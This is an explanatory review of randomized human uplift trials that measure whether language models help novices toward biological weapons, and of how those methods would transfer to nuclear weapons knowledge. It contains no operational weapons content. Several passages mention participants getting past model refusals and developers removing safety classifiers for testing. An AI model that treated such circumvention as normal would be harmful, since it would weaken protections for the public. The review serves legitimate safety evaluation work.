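# Applying Biological Misuse Uplift Trials to Nuclear Weapons Knowledge

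## What an uplift trial measures and what differs in the nuclear case

An uplift trial measures how much a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, adds to what people can do. Researchers give two groups the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, the other only the internet, and the difference between their results is the uplift. AI developers and governments want these trials to find out whether a model would help an untrained person make a weapon of mass destruction. Most trials so far have dealt with biology. Few researchers have run one on nuclear questions, and not all of the methods used in biology suit that subject.

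Researchers use different names for these experiments. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 practitioners, call them human uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection has some merit, since the measured effect can be zero or negative. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, some volunteers complained that the model's long answers slowed them down (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

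### Why an exam score is not enough

Most tests of AI models involve no human participants. A developer runs the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually marks the answers with a program, and gets a score that is comparable from year to year. By early 2025 the scores in biology had become worrying. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, as Luca Righetti recalls in a 2026 essay for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In summer 2025 Righetti helped run a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory, and those who could use AI models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than those who could not.

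*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), the report of that trial, suggests why the two results differed. Experts write the benchmark questions in their own vocabulary, and a person who can phrase such a question already knows a good deal. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when the model gives a wrong answer.

The score therefore describes the model alone, while a trial, in Righetti's account, captures the model's capability together with the participant's ability to use it. This is the strength of a trial but also a weakness, because participants who are unskilled at elicitation (getting the best help out of a model) will get poor results from a strong model. A trial with such participants may understate what a more practised user could do.

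Red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke a model into dangerous answers, is similarly limited. It can show that the model can give a dangerous answer, but not how often an ordinary user would get that answer or what the user could then do with it.

### How two arms answer the question

Participants in the treatment arm may use the model, and those in the control arm work without it. A success in the treatment arm is, on its own, weak evidence that the model helped, because the same person might have succeeded with a search engine.

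Testing the same people before and after they get the model is not enough either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few studies with a nuclear part (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Some participants wrote a plan without a model on one day and revised it with a model on a second day. Many plans would improve with a second day's work, and no group revised its plans without a model, so the whole change can't be attributed to the model. The study also compared first-day plans written with the model against first-day plans written without it, which avoids this problem.

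Even with a proper control arm, researchers need to guard against AI use within it. Search engines increasingly build AI into their results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that control participants may get AI help without looking for it. STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmark tests, and the advice it adds on uplift studies is provisional.

Randomization assigns participants to arms by chance. If participants chose for themselves, the treatment arm would fill up with people who already use models well, and it would do better for reasons unrelated to the model under test. Researchers can balance the traits they think of in advance. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, tried to give every group the same mix of experience with language models. Balancing the traits nobody measured requires randomization, which works only on average, so arms of five people each can still differ considerably.

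Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm, so that their expectations do not affect the result. Participants in an uplift trial can hardly be blinded, since they can see whether they have a chatbot. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which includes a small trial of AI help in reproducing research papers, lists this as a source of bias because knowing they have the model may change how people work. Graders can be blinded. Hong and colleagues mixed the samples from both arms before anyone tested them, and the experts who marked plans for Gupta and colleagues did not know which plans came from people with a model.

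The primary endpoint is the single outcome that researchers choose in advance to judge the trial by. Suppose a team measures eight unrelated outcomes and the model affects none of them. If each has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about one in three. A team free to choose its outcome afterwards could report only the significant one. Hong and colleagues registered their primary endpoint, completion of a set sequence of three laboratory tasks, before participants began work.

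### Two figures for one result

Take an invented trial with 100 people in each arm. Five people in the control arm complete the task, and ten in the treatment arm do. There are two ordinary ways to state the result:

- The risk ratio is the success rate in the treatment arm divided by the rate in the control arm: 10% ÷ 5% = 2.
- The absolute difference is the treatment rate minus the control rate: 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points.

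("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness or a death.)

A policymaker who hears only that the model doubles the success rate cannot tell how much to worry. If 1,000 people attempted the task in the invented trial, the model would raise the number of successes from 50 to 100. If only 1 person in 1,000 could complete the task without the model, doubling the rate would add just one success.

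The absolute difference alone is also misleading. A rise from 50% to 55% is 5 points, as in the invented trial, but the risk ratio is only 1.1. Ten of every eleven people who succeed with the model would have succeeded anyway, so taking it away would remove little of the danger, whereas in the invented trial it would remove half. A decision to restrict a model needs both the absolute difference, which shows how many more people can do the task, and the risk ratio, which shows how much of the problem the model causes.

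Neither figure measures how much harm each success could do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that a modest gain may still matter more for them because they have the specialists and equipment to use it. The review calls for separate results for each kind of user, which seems right because an average over novices and experts would describe neither group.

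Both figures are also uncertain. With 100 people in each arm, the usual 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) for the invented risk ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. The result is therefore compatible with a model that somewhat lowers the success rate or one that raises it more than fivefold.

The difficulty of the task matters as much as the number of people. If almost everybody in the control arm succeeds, the model has little room to help, which researchers call a ceiling effect. When 95% of the control arm succeeds, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, however good the model is. In a floor effect, almost nobody succeeds in either arm, so there are too few successes to compare. Hong and colleagues had a floor effect on their primary endpoint. The Los Alamos pilot came closer to a ceiling effect, since three of the five people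 without a model finished the task within two attempts, though staff helped those who got stuck.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should pick a task that hardly anyone in the control arm can complete. On its own, this advice is risky because the task may also be too hard for the treatment arm. They also suggest splitting the task into segments and letting each participant attempt every segment, even after failing one. Researchers could then still compare the arms if few participants completed the whole task.

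### Knowledge, skill and materials

A person who sets out to do something dangerous needs more than information, and a trial may test only one of the requirements. One requirement is written knowledge, which includes the facts, procedures and order of steps that a person can read and repeat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is a study of written knowledge, in which novices answered questions and did computer work but no laboratory work.

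Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice or from a teacher and find hard to put into writing. In a biology laboratory, it includes working without contaminating a sample and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in practical ability, not in knowledge. The difference showed in an early version of their pilot, when volunteers got confident instructions from the model to press a red button on equipment that had none. An instruction like that might pass on a written test even though nobody could follow it in the laboratory.

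The remaining requirement is access to materials, which participants in the biology trials are given. Hong and colleagues provided a stocked laboratory and did not test whether participants could acquire the materials themselves. That is defensible in biology because people of modest means can get common equipment and reagents, as Romero-Severson and colleagues note. They contrast this with nuclear threats, which governments can limit by controlling the material.

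### What changes when the subject is nuclear

Biological uplift trials can use safer stand-ins for dangerous agents. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial tried to produce a virus that causes no known disease, and instruments measured what they had made. A nuclear trial has no comparable product to measure, because nobody can give participants fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Gupta and colleagues instead asked for written plans, and experts estimated how likely each was to succeed. The study found no "material" nuclear uplift, meaning a gain both statistically significant and large enough to matter, but this finding rests on expert opinion of written plans, a limitation acknowledged for all the study's domains. The nuclear plans covered acquiring and moving fissile material but not building a device. This scope is easier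 to defend than the reliance on expert opinion, because Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, treat access to material as the main bottleneck for a non-state group. However, the trial did not test any step after the material is obtained and moved.

Many of the correct answers are classified. To mark participants' work, a grader needs a ground truth, meaning the correct answer or a verified result. In the United States, much of this information is Restricted Data, the legal category for secret information on nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. A team without access to it can record how long participants took and how confident they felt, but cannot always tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. The trial in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* had a mild form of this problem. It had no verified ground truth beyond the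 published results, so the researchers could measure speed and recovery from setbacks but could not assess whether the outcomes were correct. In the nuclear case, the problem begins earlier, when the test is designed. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes secrecy as a significant barrier for private companies that want to design evaluations or set thresholds for danger, and it calls for tests that use no sensitive or classified information. It is unclear whether such tests would still measure what people fear.

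Few people are able and allowed to grade nuclear work. In a biology laboratory, a machine can count the living cells in a sample, and the count does not depend on who runs the machine. Written nuclear work needs an expert reader, and where the answers are secret, that reader must be a cleared grader, an expert with government permission to see classified information. The supply of experts is a constraint even without secrecy. Gupta and colleagues had 11 technical experts for the nuclear part, most of whom also served as experts for the radiological part. Two of them independently read each of roughly 180 nuclear plans, which makes at least 360 readings, or more than 30 per expert, not counting any work to settle disagreements. They accepted people with a doctorate in the field or decades of technical work at reactors. A trial closer to the weapon itself would have a much smaller pool of experts,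 most of whom already work in government laboratories.

These constraints affect some of the biologists' methods more than others, so each method has to be judged separately. A method carries over if a nuclear trial can use it unchanged. Random assignment is the obvious candidate, since it works the same way whatever the task. A method carries over with changes if it can serve the same purpose through a different procedure, as with blinded grading when the graders need security clearances. A method fails if it depends on something a nuclear trial cannot have, such as a finished product to test with instruments.

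## Biology trials with written tasks

A nuclear trial has no product to measure, so its designers will probably have to judge participants by what they write. Biologists have already done this several times. In some trials, participants wrote plans and experts estimated how likely each plan was to work. In others, participants answered questions with known answers. The results range from no detectable uplift to large uplift. Better models explain part of that range, but the trials also differed in who took part, whether the model refused to help, and how responses were scored.

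### Two studies from early 2024

Both early studies tested models that are now long out of date, so their results don't apply to current ones. Their methods and mistakes are still instructive.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote a plan for a biological attack. Each of the 12 main teams was meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. They had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed language models. Teams were assigned at random to scenarios and types of access, so that each of the four scenarios had one internet-only team and two teams with a model.

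The models kept their ordinary safeguards, but every team received a short guide to using the models, which included advice on getting past refusals. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, marked each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first marked the plans alone, then met for two days to discuss them. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest mark explained it first, followed by the expert who had given the highest and then the rest. Everyone then gave a final mark. This is a form of the Delphi method, which is used to get considered judgments from a panel.

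Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's biology and security marks using a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. One plan got 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for security, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The lower figure makes sense because a plan with the wrong biology would fail even if its logistics were good.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, was 0.64. No main team's plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack.

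Twelve plans are too few to support that conclusion firmly. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the model's effect, so the data are compatible with a gain of most of a point. A single unusual team could also shift the result. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario and got the lowest mark of the four control teams. Without it, the control average would be 3.70 instead of 3.52, a change nearly as large as the difference between the arms.

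One of the two models also refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to search engines. The study therefore provides some evidence about a 2023 chatbot with safeguards, but very little about what the same model could have done if it had not refused.

RAND also ran three extra teams. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 plans. Judging by the chat logs, this team seems to have done well because it read the academic literature carefully, rather than because it was skilled at getting answers from the model. It had also started late, only four experts scored its plan, and the plan never went through the meeting. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was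 on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. Three extra teams are weak evidence for this, but it fits the rest of the results. It also means that a small trial may mostly measure differences between the teams rather than the effect of the model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) instead tested individuals, and a larger number of them. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The study randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, which made four arms of 25. Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and all but two finished. They did five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Each task dealt with a different agent so that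 nobody would learn a complete process by taking part.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts gained more from the model than the students did, but because the two groups used different versions, the trial can't show whether the cause was the experts' expertise or the version they used.

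The biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and a rubric listing the points a good answer should contain. One expert marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, a second expert confirmed the marks, and a language model checked them again. The five outcomes were accuracy, completeness and innovation, each scored on a 10-point scale, plus the time taken and how hard participants found the task.

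The model raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness scores by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. It saved no time. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects.

Part of the gain in completeness could come from a difference in note-taking. Language models write at length, so a person who copies their output will include many details. Someone who searches the web may find the same details but not write them down.

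### The dispute over multiple comparisons

None of the differences OpenAI found between the arms were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the arms on five outcomes for each of five tasks in two groups, making 50 comparisons. Correcting for 50 comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed nothing else.

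Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, focused on the footnote. Statisticians use the correction to guard against researchers testing many hypotheses in the hope that one will succeed. He thought OpenAI had not done this, because whether the model made people more accurate was the one obvious question from the start. Walsh (2024), reviewing both early studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the correction as the core of the public criticism of OpenAI's analysis.

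Marcus has a good point about accuracy, which is closer than the other outcomes to what people fear. However, OpenAI's account does not name a primary endpoint fixed in advance. Completeness improved almost as much as accuracy for the experts and more than accuracy for the students, and a critic could have made the same case for completeness. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and already make significance easier to reach. If the company had registered total accuracy as its primary endpoint before the sessions began, there would have been little to dispute.

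The correction prevents false alarms, but it also makes the trial more likely to miss effects that might matter. With 25 people in each arm, an uncorrected one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). At a threshold of 0.001, the true difference has to be nearly 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance. OpenAI acknowledged this problem, writing that for dangerous capabilities a missed effect may be far more harmful than a false alarm, and that standard methods mostly guard against the false alarm.

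Marcus goes further and argues that with biological weapons even a tiny effect could change the world. Taken literally, that would make any positive difference alarming, even though about half of trials would show one by chance if the model had no effect. It seems more useful to report the range of plausible effect sizes, which a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" hides, and let the people who decide on safeguards judge that range.

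### Planning trials with the safeguards removed

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has since run trials with a task like RAND's and a model like the one used in OpenAI's expert arm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, summarises one of them. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

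In March 2025, Anthropic reported that novices in its planning tests did somewhat better with the model, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail in practice. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections.

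The groups were very small for such an important decision. Suppose all nine people in one group score 30%, while in the other group eight score 30% and one scores 90%. The averages are 30% and about 37%, so the reported uplift would be 1.2 times, even though one able participant produced all of it. Random assignment does not prevent this in groups of nine.

Later trials used people with more training. In the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as those with only the internet. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gave average scores of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, out of a maximum of 1, a ratio of about 1.7. The difference was statistically significant, though experts did not judge even the best plans fully viable. On a 100-point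 scale, the gain was 27 points, compared with about 9 for OpenAI's experts two years earlier. The tasks and rubrics differ, so these two gains cannot be used to estimate a growth rate, but they are consistent with models having become much more useful to people who already know biology.

In all of these trials, a developer tested its own product. Walsh notes that company funding leaves a perceived conflict of interest, but also that outside researchers do not automatically get access to unreleased or modified models. RAND's independent teams, for example, had to work with uncooperative chatbots. Using an outside marker such as Deloitte addresses only part of the conflict, because the company still chooses the task, the participants and the score that counts as concerning.

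### A larger study of novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, is the most informative of the written studies and found the clearest uplift. Participants mostly answered difficult biology questions with fixed answers, and also did some programming and design work on a computer, rather than writing attack plans. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, which allowed comparisons between novices who had a model, novices who did not, models alone and, on four of the benchmarks, human experts.

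There were two groups of participants:

- Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the fixed-answer questions over two months. Each of them worked sometimes with models and sometimes without.
- Forty-seven people with a background in science or engineering, all of whom could program, did the longer computing tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one arm, and most people did a single task.

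The researchers classed all participants as biology novices based on self-reports, but this label was slightly too broad. One control participant's notes mention past laboratory work, and some people in both groups had experience testing language models.

Participants in the treatment arm could use several commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They could check one model's answer against another's, which is more realistic than having only a single model. The control arm had ordinary web search with the AI summaries switched off. The researchers logged all model use on their own platform. They could not rule out use elsewhere, but most of the people answering written questions were hourly staff with no bonus for good scores, so they had little reason to cheat.

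Time limits ranged from 90 minutes per question on four of the benchmarks to 13 hours. The study's summary emphasizes the 13-hour limit, but that limit applied only to one long virology task.

On three of the benchmarks, participants got credit for a question only if they selected every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. Participants with models also did better on a more lenient measure, which counted how many changes would turn an answer into the right one.

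The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. However, it labels the interval as that of an odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), whereas a risk ratio compares their chances of success. Controls got about 5% of questions right, so their odds were 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%, which matches the study's statement that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy with models was therefore about three and a half times that of controls, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points.

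That is still a large effect, and chance is a poor explanation for it. But novices with some of the best models of early 2025 got more than 80% of these questions wrong.

The gain from model access varied by task. On virology troubleshooting, participants with model access scored 27.7% and controls scored 5.1%. On questions about handling human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. On one programming task, both groups scored zero. On the 13-hour virology task, controls scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

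The researchers suggest that this last task showed no uplift because they gave every participant the scientific paper on which it was based. Participants therefore no longer had to work out what to read. This task is harder to interpret than the others because its instructions mistakenly left out part of what the rubric was supposed to mark. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for trial design because the materials researchers give both arms at the start can remove much of the uplift they set out to measure.

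Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The experts scored 22.2% on virology troubleshooting. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no models. Experts with models and 90 minutes might have outscored both groups, but the study did not test this.

### Why alternation is not randomization

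The ten people who answered the fixed-answer questions alternated between conditions rather than being assigned at random, doing one task with models and the next without. Each person therefore serves as their own control, and anyone cleverer or more diligent than the others scores higher in both conditions. This is a big advantage with only ten people, because in two arms of five, one gifted person could decide the result. Alternation also spreads the effect of two months' practice fairly evenly between the conditions.

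Alternation is predictable, so a participant who knows that the next task comes with a model can save effort on the current one. In this study, participants also picked their next task from a shared list, under a rule that steered them to the benchmark with the fewest completed tasks. The rule limited their choice, but participants who knew which condition came next could still have favored questions that suited it. Assigning the condition by coin toss after each question was chosen would have prevented this.

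Assigning tasks in a regular pattern can also confound the comparison with something else, such as time of day. A participant who does two tasks a day might always work without a model in the morning and with one in the afternoon, so the comparison would partly measure the difference between mornings and afternoons. Random assignment breaks such links on average, and it justifies the usual calculation of how often luck alone would produce a given difference.

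Learning can carry over too. A novice who has just spent an hour with a model that explained how cell cultures get contaminated knows more when answering the next question without a model. This would raise control scores and make the uplift look smaller than it is. Random order would not remove the effect, and only separate groups of people, like the 47 programmers, avoid it altogether. If each person is to work in both conditions, a sensible compromise is to pair the tasks and flip a coin to decide which one in each pair comes with the model.

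The number of answers can also make the study look larger than it was. The six fixed-answer benchmarks contained 206 questions, most of them answered by two people, but all of the roughly 390 answers came from the same ten participants. The researchers used statistical models that account for differences between people to analyse how participants wrote and worked, but no analysis can show how other people would have done. The result is therefore much better evidence about those ten people than about novices in general.

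None of this is likely to account for the result. A gain this large would remain even if effort were quite uneven, and carry-over would have reduced it. The weakness would matter far more in a trial that found a small difference.

### Why the models often did better alone

On most benchmarks with available data, the best model alone beat novices using models. On questions about molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. On another set of practical biology questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Participants could have improved their scores by pasting the question into a model and copying the answer.

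In their notes, 83% of the participants with models described checking what the models told them, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Checking is good practice for somebody who can recognise a correct answer, but a novice who compares a right answer with a convincing wrong one may well discard the right one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

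The comparison with the best model is also somewhat unfair to the novices, because researchers can pick out that model after seeing all the scores, whereas a participant has to guess which one to trust. The novices compared better with the average model, and both scored about 41% on questions about human pathogens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, assisted novices scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that set posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

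Novices in a trial can therefore score well below what they could have scored by simply accepting the model's answers. This applies only when the task is a fully written question, and someone planning an attack would have to work out what to ask.

The study also claims that 89.6% of participants with models had no trouble getting past safeguards. This figure comes from participants' written comments, which a language model sorted into categories. Anyone who did not mention difficulty was counted as having had none, though some may have met refusals without mentioning them. It is safer to say that few participants complained. OpenAI's students and several of RAND's teams, who were asking for help with openly dangerous tasks, complained much more.

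### What a written score can and cannot show

Written trials are good at measuring whether a model helps people find and assemble information. They are cheap enough to repeat, participants can attempt many tasks, and markers need not know who had the model. More open tasks need more expert labour to mark. RAND let its teams plan whatever they liked within a scenario and needed eight experts for 15 plans. OpenAI asked for specific answers, so two experts with a rubric could mark 100 people. Fixed-answer questions need experts only to write them. But reducing the labour of marking also limits what participants can show, since a rubric or an answer key rewards only the solutions its writer thought of. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by marking innovation separately.

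The marks are less precise than their decimal places suggest. At RAND's two-day meeting, discussion alone led the experts to lower the average plan's mark by more than half a point, over twice the difference between the teams with and without models. This did not bias the comparison, because all 12 main plans went through the same meeting, but it means a mark of 4 has no fixed meaning outside the panel that gave it.

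Scoring rules can hide information too. Under OpenAI's rubric, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the answer. OpenAI reasoned that an early failure would stop the work in practice. Walsh objects that someone who makes one early error and gets everything else right scores about the same as someone who knows nothing. The rule suits an estimate of whether a plan would succeed, but not a study of what the model taught people. A trial meant to measure both should record each step separately before combining them. Walsh also suggests comparing why plans failed, since two plans with the same low mark may need very different amounts of repair.

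No score so far corresponds to a known level of danger. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning and found that more people reached it with the model on almost every task, but the increases were not statistically significant. It also said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Written trials offer no obvious way to find out, because nobody carries out the plans. RAND's experts could call a plan "likely to succeed", but nobody can check that judgment against an outcome.

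Participants are also poor judges of whether their answers are right. In the 2026 study of novices, people who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. A confident mistake that would lose one question on a written test can ruin weeks of laboratory work, and the person may not learn which step went wrong.

Finally, the markers read some text written by the model. The 2026 study found that answers from people with models were longer and often seemed to contain model-generated text. This earns nothing extra on questions with fixed answers, but a marker using a rubric gives credit for a correct paragraph whoever wrote it. The score then shows that the participant has a better document, but not that they understand it or could follow it in a laboratory.

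## Biology trials in a working laboratory

Researchers have to observe novices in a laboratory to find out whether they can turn a model's advice into results, and few have done so. The only large randomized trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, and Hong and colleagues published its results in February 2026. The other evidence is a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos and a few sentences from a British government institute about its unpublished studies.

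### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Of the 153 people who enrolled, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and another third from other sciences or engineering, so "novice" here means someone with little laboratory experience who may still know some biology. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for staying to the end.

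All participants first took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the treatment arm and 76 to the control arm. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. They worked alone, and the two arms used separate rooms.

Both arms could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or message anyone. Firewalls blocked the control arm from AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. In an exit survey, four control participants admitted occasionally using AI to study, but excluding these participants did not change the conclusions.

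The treatment arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start. The developers had switched off their safety classifiers, which screen conversations and block dangerous ones, so participants should have had fewer answers blocked than ordinary customers.

The trial had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, which models the path to building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no procedure. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

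The researchers judged success by comparing laboratory measurements, such as an automated count of living cells, with numerical thresholds they had set in advance. Two couriers collected the samples, which were labeled only with a code, and no other staff knew which arm a sample came from.

This blinding proved useful after the last session, when the researchers cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had supplied too little material for the original to be realistic. Such a late change would normally raise concerns about bias, but the people making it still did not know which participants were in which arm. Experts marking written nuclear work would also need to be blinded to the arms if they revised a rubric partway through.

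### The main result

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These figures include the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, whom the researchers counted as failures.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
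|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The bottom row is too uncertain to show whether models help, because only nine participants succeeded across both groups. If two of the five successful control participants had spoiled a sample in the last week, the risk ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 0.79, and the result might have been reported as a modest benefit.

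The interval is consistent with the model cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds would raise the novices' success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial like this would miss an increase of that size about two times in three.

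The result is evidence against a very large effect. The interval for the absolute difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better. Before the results came out, biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points, which is well outside the interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise success rates as much as these groups predicted, but only weak evidence on whether the models had any effect.

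The trial also settled how many novices could do this work with the internet alone, which Righetti, in his essay for METR (2026), says was previously "a major point of disagreement". Roughly one in fifteen could, which gives later trials a baseline, although participants did the tasks separately and didn't have to complete a single project from start to finish.

### Cell culture and the pooled estimate

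The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 69% of the treatment arm succeeded, compared with 55% of controls (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and made a median of three attempts instead of four.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and the p-value fell to 0.025. That p-value overstates the evidence, because the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several. Restricting the analysis to regular attenders also weakens the protection of randomization, because the arms may have lost different sorts of people, though it is mildly reassuring that they lost similar numbers (12 and 13). The faster completion and smaller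 number of attempts also suggest a benefit, so some real benefit in cell culture seems more likely than not.

Because successes on the harder tasks were rare, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single post hoc analysis, meaning one planned after the trial. Their statistical model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related but not identical, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the other tasks. The model also allows for some people being more skilled than others at all the tasks.

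For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range. The interval's upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. The estimated probability that models help at all was about 86%.

The analysis relies heavily on borrowing information across tasks. For the core sequence, it gave a risk ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The difference comes from the other tasks, and most of the successes were in micropipetting and cell culture. A sceptic could fairly question whether help with keeping cells alive is good evidence of help with cloning, where the treatment arm did slightly worse. The figure of 1.42 is probably the best single guess available, but it reuses the same data and shouldn't count as a second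 finding.

### Progress short of success

To measure partial progress, the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm completed each one. The treatment arm was ahead on 21 steps, all but the final step of cloning. In its own summary, Active Site counts 17 steps and puts the treatment arm ahead on 16. For each of the four tasks, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

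The lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so if a few more people in one arm start the task, that arm can stay ahead at every later step. Some early steps also require very little, such as reporting that you have started or requesting materials, whether or not they are the right ones. In cloning, participants with models made their first request sooner than controls but were about as likely to ask for the right materials. Part of the lead could therefore reflect a greater willingness to start, which models seem good at encouraging, rather than better work.

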